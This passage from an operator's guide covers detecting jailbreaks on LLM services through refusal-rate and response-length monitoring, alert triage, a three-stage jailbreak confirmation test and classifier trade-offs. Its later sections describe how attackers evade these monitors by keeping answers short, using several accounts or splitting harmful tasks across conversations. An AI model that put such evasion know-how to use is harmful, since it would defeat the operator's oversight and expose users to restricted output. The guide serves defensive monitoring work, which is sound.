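ΔR is the change in the overall refusal rate. For each segment, w₀ and w₁ are the shares of requests before and after the change, and r₀ and r₁ are the corresponding refusal rates. The first sum is the effect of changes in the traffic mix, and the second is the effect of changes in refusal rates within segments.

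In the example, chat contributes (0.5 − 0.8) × 4, or −1.2 percentage points, to the first sum, and coding contributes (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.5, or +0.15. The total is −1.05 points, the whole fall from 3.3% to 2.25%, and the second sum is zero. For length, the same formula gives −0.3 × 400, or −120 tokens, for chat and 0.3 × 1,200, or +360, for coding, for a total of +240.

Suppose that a jailbreak also lowers the chat refusal rate from 4% to 3.6%. The overall rate falls to 2.05%. The change in traffic mix still accounts for 1.05 points of the fall, but the second sum is now 0.5 × (3.6 − 4), or −0.2 points. On a service with 100,000 requests a day, that is 200 fewer refusals a day. An operator could easily overlook this drop after learning that coding traffic had grown.

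For the daily chart, the operator can apply the old traffic shares to the new refusal rates. If only the mix changes, this adjusted rate stays at 3.3%. With the jailbreak, it falls to 0.8 × 3.6% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 2.98%, a drop of 0.32 points instead of 0.2, because chat counts for 80% of requests instead of 50%. Either weighting is reasonable, but the operator should use the same one consistently.

The decomposition can only separate segments that the operator has defined. On Weidener and colleagues' benign prompts, four Claude models together refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. If a laboratory switched from predicting structures to designing enzymes, refusals in a single "biology" segment would rise sharply, and the formula would count the rise as a change within the segment.

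A new product has no earlier refusal rate to put in the formula. The operator can use its current rate for both r₀ and r₁, which attributes the product's whole effect to the change in traffic mix. But this would hide an attack on the product, so someone should read a sample of its traffic before using its first weeks as a baseline.

An attack may also change the traffic mix. If people discover that the coding assistant will write restricted material as code, coding requests will increase and the formula will attribute the resulting change to the mix. The operator should therefore check which accounts are sending the additional requests and what they are asking for.

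### Other changes in traffic

A new business customer may bring prompts in another language, and a school term may bring thousands of essay questions. Kireyev found that refusals concentrate in risky prompts, so the overall refusal rate can fall just because a new group of users asks mostly safe questions. Comparing a month with the same month last year helps account for seasonal changes, provided the system hasn't also changed.

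A new feature can change the form of requests without changing their subject. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, spaces between digits caused Claude Fable 5.1 to refuse, but two other Claude models refused none of the requests. A feature that reformats numbers might therefore affect one model's refusal rate and not another's. Long conversations can also affect refusals. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate an environment, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 refused more often when a task depended on something much earlier in the session.

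**One heavy account.** Suppose the chat and coding service, before its growth, has 100,000 requests a day, and one customer's software adds another 25,000. The system refuses none of the added requests and answers each with 1,500 tokens. The overall refusal rate falls from 3.3% to 2.64%, and the mean length rises from 560 tokens to 748. Excluding the account returns the figures to 3.3% and 560 tokens, but the operator still has to check whether the account is harvesting answers.

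An operator may hire people to attack its own system in a red-team exercise. These testers will cause many refusals and perhaps some real jailbreaks. The operator should record their accounts and the dates of the exercise, and exclude only those accounts from the baseline. If it dismissed every alert during the exercise, it could miss a real attacker. Alerts from the testers' accounts also show whether the monitoring works.

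### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | Refusal rate | Response length | Distinguishing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Up or down | Up or down | Run old and new versions side by side |
| Safe-completion training | Often down, sometimes up | Usually up | Count full answers separately from partial ones |
| Edited system prompt | Up or down | Up or down | Send the probe set with both prompts |
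| Looser filter | Down | Up if the filter used to cut responses off | Chart blocks separately from written refusals |
| Higher token limit | Little change | Up | Count responses that reached the old limit |
| Silent update | Up or down | Up or down | Compare probe results from before and after |
| Lost attachments | Up or down | Often down | Send a test file with a known answer |
| Different traffic mix | Up or down | Up or down | Apply the old shares to the new segment figures |
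| One heavy account | Towards that account's rate | Towards that account's average | Recalculate without the account |
| Red-team exercise | Usually up | Up or down | Recalculate without the testers' accounts |
| Spreading jailbreak | Down on the affected topic, but overall up or down | Usually up on the affected topic | Read answers to restricted requests; plain probes stay the same |

Several causes can be present at once, so an operator who finds one still has to check whether it is large enough to explain the whole change.

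### Resetting the baseline

After an update, the old baseline may trigger an alert every day. But if the operator simply takes the new level as normal, it may include an attack that began at about the same time. These rules reduce that risk:

1. **Estimate the effect before the full release.** If the staged rollout shows 2.7% refusals on the new version and 3.3% on the old one, the full release should settle near 2.7%. If it settles at 2.2%, the update doesn't explain the other half a point. On 100,000 requests a day, that is 500 refusals.

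2. **Check the estimate for attacks.** A jailbreak that works only on the new version could already be present in the staged rollout. The probe set gives a second estimate that real users can't influence. Someone should also read a sample of the new version's answers to restricted requests, especially those that the old version refuses.

3. **Keep some accounts on the old version.** If the provider still offers it, leaving 5% of accounts there for a few weeks gives the operator a comparison. A fall in that group can't come from the update.

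4. **Use temporary limits.** The operator can centre them on the level from the staged rollout and make them wider than usual until the new version has a full reference period of its own.

5. **Leave direct checks running.** Searches for marker strings, limits on an account's total output and reviews of full answers to restricted requests don't depend on the old refusal rate. There is no reason to pause them during a release.

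6. **Reset only what changed.** An update to the coding assistant doesn't justify a new baseline for chat. If only the traffic mix has changed, the operator should update the segments' shares and keep their refusal rates and lengths as they were.

7. **Write down the reason.** The record should give the old and new levels, the size of the change that the operator can explain, the evidence for it, and the name of the person who approved the reset. If investigators later discover that a jailbreak began in the week of the release, they can return to the old baseline and recalculate.

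## How to check an alert

An alert means only that a refusal rate or response length has crossed its limit. To find the cause, an operator can start with checks that take minutes and need no conversation text, then read responses only if those checks don't explain the change.

### The log and the latest release

The log itself may be wrong. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing the events an application sends with those that reach the analysis software. The paper argues for better monitoring but doesn't test any, so the following example shows why this comparison is useful. Suppose a service refuses 2,440 of its 100,000 daily requests, and 800 of those refusals are provider-side blocks. If a software update stops recording blocked requests, the log will show 1,640 refusals in 99,200 requests. The refusal rate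 will appear to fall from 2.44% to 1.65%, about three times the drop caused by the jailbreak in the earlier example.

The operator should also run the refusal labeller on its saved, hand-checked responses and look for recent edits to the labelling rules. A length alert may have a technical cause too. Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, offers a rule that counts long requests from each source as possible jailbreak attempts. Splunk lists complex questions, large documents, batch jobs and overloaded machines among the known causes of false alarms.

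The next step is to check whether a release caused the alert. Version tags show what changed and when, and a probe set shows whether the system now behaves differently. Zhang and colleagues also suggest recording which policy rule led to each refusal. If an update accidentally switches off one rule, refusals under that rule will drop to zero while refusals under the other rules continue as before.

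### The segment, the accounts and the prompts

If the log is sound and no release explains the change, the operator can use the decomposition to find the segment where it happened. Within that segment, it can rank accounts by how many refusals are missing:

missing refusals = requests × usual refusal rate − actual refusals

In the earlier example, the system normally refuses 450 of 500 requests on restricted topics (90%) but now refuses only 200, so 250 refusals are missing. Suppose three accounts together sent 200 of the requests and received 10 refusals. They would normally have received 180, so they account for 170 of the missing 250. The operator should read their conversations first. If the missing refusals are instead spread thinly over hundreds of accounts, a change in the system or a widely shared jailbreak is more likely.

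For response length, the same ranking uses extra tokens, which are an account's total minus its number of requests times the usual mean.

The operator can also group prompts that share a long passage of text. People often reuse a jailbreak by keeping most of the wording and changing only the question. Many accounts sending the same 300 words followed by different questions could be sharing a jailbreak, although a business's software may also put identical instructions in front of every request. An operator that can't pass prompts between its products may still be able to compare them. *BinaryShield* (2025) proposes that services share fingerprints of attack prompts instead of the prompts themselves.

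### Reading a sample

A random sample of all traffic is a poor way to clear an alert. If someone reads 300 of the day's 100,000 responses and finds none harmful, the rest could still include about 1,000 harmful responses, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the 300 come from a suspicious group of 2,000 and none are harmful, the group probably contains no more than about 18 harmful responses.

The operator needs two samples, one from the accounts and prompts responsible for most of the change and a random one from the rest of the segment. The random sample shows whether the problem extends beyond those accounts and prompts. An operator that normally deletes all text can save responses from that segment for a few days if its privacy rules allow, but this will capture the attack only if it continues.

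A content classifier can sort the selected responses, and a person can then read everything it flags and some of what it doesn't. The classifier should see the request together with the response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier reading both together let through about half as many serious jailbreaks per thousand attempts as a pair of classifiers reading them separately. Attackers in that study had gotten the model to answer in coded language that looked harmless without the question.

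If an assistant can use tools, reviewers also need to look at what it did. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts. When malicious instructions came from a compromised tool, monitors that focused on the assistant's actions reached an AUC of 0.99, while those that focused on content had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than chance.

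For suspected data extraction, the operator can search an account's responses, both singly and together, for marker strings and copied passages.

### Confirming a jailbreak

When reviewers find a restricted answer, the operator still has to work out whether a reusable jailbreak produced it or the model just happened to answer. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) gives the best-measured test for telling these cases apart. The test has three stages:

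1. A moderation tool checks the system's response. If the response isn't harmful, the test stops.
2. A language model separates the harmful question from the text around it. GPT-4o-mini did this with 95% accuracy.
3. Software inserts ten other harmful questions into the surrounding text, one at a time, and sends each version to a test model. The questions come from ten categories of harm, and the researchers chose ones that their test models consistently refused when asked plainly. If the answers cover at least five categories, the software labels the text a jailbreak.

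Counting categories prevents the common error of mistaking repeated answers to one question for evidence of a reusable jailbreak. When the original prompt is long, the test model may answer the old question ten times instead of the new one. All ten answers would be harmful, but they would belong to one category, so the text would not count as reusable.

The researchers tested this on 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 ordinary ones from February to December 2023. It caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful output and wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary prompts. It caught only 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts, because the first stage drops any prompt that didn't get a harmful response. Most of that gap matters little to an operator looking for successful attacks. But some of the dropped prompts paired a working jailbreak with a mild question, and the test would catch those jailbreaks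 only if someone reused the same text with a more harmful request.

Some false positives were harmful questions that the test model answered without any jailbreak. Others were innocent prompts containing words such as "wound" or "abuse", which the moderation tool sometimes mistook for harmful content.

These results have several limits. The researchers simulated about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks by drawing repeatedly from 76 texts and adding harmful questions. They covered only single-message jailbreaks written by hand, and assumed that attackers would not adapt to the detector. All the data are from 2023, so the figures may not hold for current models and attacks.

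The test model was Mistral-7B, a small open model that sometimes answers harmful questions even without a jailbreak. A jailbreak may work on Mistral but fail on the operator's system, or the reverse. The operator should therefore run the third stage on a copy of its own system, without customer data or working tools. It should first check that the copy refuses the ten questions when they are asked without a jailbreak. It should also get the provider's agreement, since the test deliberately sends harmful requests.

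### Why narrowing comes first

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on which responses the operator tests. The table applies the published error rates to a full day's traffic and to 2,000 responses the operator has already picked out as suspicious.

| | All traffic | Pre-selected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Successful jailbreaks among them | 300 | 200 |
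| Successful jailbreaks caught | 288 | 192 |
| False flags | 997 | 18 |
| Flags that are correct | 22% | 91% |
| Successful jailbreaks missed, out of 300 | 12 | 108 |

The test is equally accurate in both columns. Narrowing raises the share of flags that are correct because successful jailbreaks make up 10% of the selected responses but only 0.3% of all traffic. It also saves money, since the third stage requires ten extra responses for every prompt that reaches it.

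The last row shows that the selection left out 100 successful jailbreaks, so the test could not find them. An operator that wants to know how far an attack has spread should search the rest of the traffic for the jailbreak text it has already confirmed, which is much easier than looking for unknown jailbreaks.

The 91% is also likely too high. The 1% false positive rate comes from ordinary prompts, while the pre-selected group will contain many of the harmful questions and sensitive words that caused the false positives. If the rate in that group were 5%, the test would produce 90 false flags, and about 68% of all flags would be correct. People could still check that many flags by hand.

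### Acting on the result

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Missing records or a faulty labeller | Repair the log, recalculate the figures and close the alert if they return to normal |
| A release or a change in traffic explains the whole change | Record the evidence and close the alert |
| A release or a change in traffic explains only part of it | Keep the alert open for the rest |
| One account is getting restricted answers | Block or limit the account, then search for its prompts elsewhere |
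| A jailbreak works from many accounts | Add it to the filters, report it to the provider and test the system again |
| A response has exposed protected data | Cut off access to the source, replace any exposed passwords or keys and notify the people affected |
| No explanation | Keep the alert open and take another sample |

Blocking one account does little to stop a jailbreak that other people already have, so the operator also has to fix the weakness it exploits. The operator can then repeat the third stage of the confirmation test to see whether the system now refuses. If the refusal rate rises after the fix, it may only be because people are retrying the old jailbreak.

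### Running a content classifier on every response

An operator could skip most of this procedure by having a classifier check every response as the model writes it. The main objection used to be cost. An earlier version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, increased computing costs by 23%. It also refused 0.38% of production traffic, which would be 380 refusals a day for an operator with 100,000 daily requests. Most of those refusals would probably affect innocent customers.

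Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic have since built a system that adds only 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation of classifiers did. It runs a very light check on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a full classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it sent about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier and flagged 0.05% of requests. The paper doesn't report how many of these flags were correct.

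The light check reads the model's internal calculations, so an operator that rents a model can't copy the check. An intermediate version used a small separate classifier for the first stage and added about 28% as much computing as the previous generation did. An operator that can run or rent two classifiers could do something similar. Token counts and provider-flagged refusals still take far less computing to collect.

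The privacy difference between a classifier and the software that labels written refusals is smaller than it seems, because both have to read each response and neither has to save more than its result. Only response length and provider-side blocks require no reading by the operator. Using an outside company's classifier raises a greater privacy concern, because another organisation then handles customers' conversations.

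A classifier's clearest advantage is speed. It can stop a harmful response partway through, while a change in the refusal rate shows only after many responses have gone out. In the earlier control-chart example, the CUSUM raised an alarm on the fifth day of the jailbreak. At 300 harmful answers a day, about 1,500 would have reached users by then.

However, classifiers can miss attacks that differ from their training data. *JailbreaksOverTime* trained a detector on one month of prompts and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. A detector retrained every week on its own predictions caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, as many as one retrained on correct labels. But when the first training set covered a week instead of a month, a detector retrained on its own predictions did slightly worse at a 1% false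 positive rate than one that was never retrained.

Retraining also didn't prepare the detector for unfamiliar kinds of attack. The researchers tested it on two types of computer-generated jailbreak that weren't in its training data. Among prompts that produced harmful output, it caught 10% of one type and 14% of the other. The three-stage confirmation test caught 51% and 79%, because it measures what a prompt makes a model do instead of how the prompt is worded.

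A fall in the refusal rate doesn't depend on how an attack is worded, which is the best reason to keep measuring it alongside a classifier. The Anthropic classifiers also cover only one group of dangers, so they wouldn't detect a jailbreak that made a shop's assistant write malware or reveal another customer's address.

### Detection without stored text

Some operators can keep only numbers, and one widely repeated experiment suggests that they lose very little. *Can LLM Attack Detection Work Without Storing Any Conversation Text?* (Data Party THU) describes a system that calculates 28 measurements from each conversation and then deletes the text. Eleven of the measurements, such as token growth and repeated attempts, don't depend on what anyone wrote. The system's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.982 out of 1 with all 28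 measurements and 0.968 with only those eleven.

This article and DeepHub IMBA's *Can Prompt Injection Be Detected Without Storing Conversation Logs?* are both condensed republications of the original source. Neither names the experiment's author, and both put the link to the original behind a login. One of them misreads the result, claiming that a system without stored dialogue can detect "roughly 98.5% of attacks". That figure is the ratio of two F1 scores and doesn't directly measure how many attacks the system caught.

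The experiment was also an easy test. A small Llama model generated all the conversations from eight scripted scenarios. In one kind of attack, the attacker kept retrying after refusals, and in another, the attacker filled the conversation with text, so measuring retries and token growth was bound to catch both. But the system initially caught only about 75% of jailbreaks, and the improvement came from a score that requires reading the text. DeepHub IMBA also acknowledges that attackers may not behave differently from normal users.

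*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) gives a more cautious estimate. It tested detectors on records of AI assistants using software tools, and detection without access to the content reached an AUC of 0.64. This is close to the 0.651 that *VerbosityGuard* found for response length alone, although the two studies measured different things. The tool-call study used research datasets, and in one of them all the attacks targeted a single model. At this level of accuracy, an operator can use stored numbers to decide where to look, but not to justify blocking a customer.

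### Attackers who stay inconspicuous

An attacker who knows that an operator measures response length can keep each answer short, and one who expects limits on each account can use several accounts. An attacker can also split a harmful task into parts that look innocent, which affects the refusal rate as well as response length.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested divided tasks on nine commercial models with two harmful goals. An attempt counted as successful if it achieved at least half of the items on a checklist. Success averaged 18.7% when the whole task was in one prompt, 26% when it was spread over one conversation and 37.4% when each part had its own conversation. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the parts were in separate conversations. An attack split across conversations may therefore produce neither the early rise in refusals that failed attempts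 cause nor a later fall. Dividing the task made little difference for two of the models.

A detector that judged each conversation separately also missed most of these attacks. It found only 44.6% of them, though 96.2% of its flags were correct. Isak and Dressman's own detector found 75.0%. It keeps a checklist for each account of the harmful capabilities that the system's answers have provided, and flags the account once it has collected enough of them for a known kind of attack. Items stay on the checklist, so harmless conversations can't dilute the record.

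Their test set contained roughly equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases, so a much smaller share of flags would be correct in ordinary traffic, where attacks are rarer. Experts must also describe each kind of attack in advance. The detector tracks each user ID separately, so it would miss an attacker who divides the work between accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment method, device or internet address, but they didn't test this.

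### Evidence from real incidents

No public account appears to describe a real attack that an operator first noticed through a change in refusal rate or response length, so the case for these signals rests on reasoning and experiments. The lack of reports doesn't prove that the signals fail, because operators may have caught attacks this way without publishing anything.

The best-documented cases were discovered by means other than refusal rates or response length. Academic researchers reported the training-data leak from ChatGPT, and Anthropic says it used patterns in the requests to detect the bulk harvesting of Claude's answers.

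An operator can collect better evidence from its own alerts. If it records the outcome of each one, after a year it will know whether, say, 2 or 20 out of 60 were real attacks. To estimate how many attacks raised no alert, it can take every attack it learned about from a customer, a researcher or a classifier, and check whether the refusal rate or response length changed at the time.
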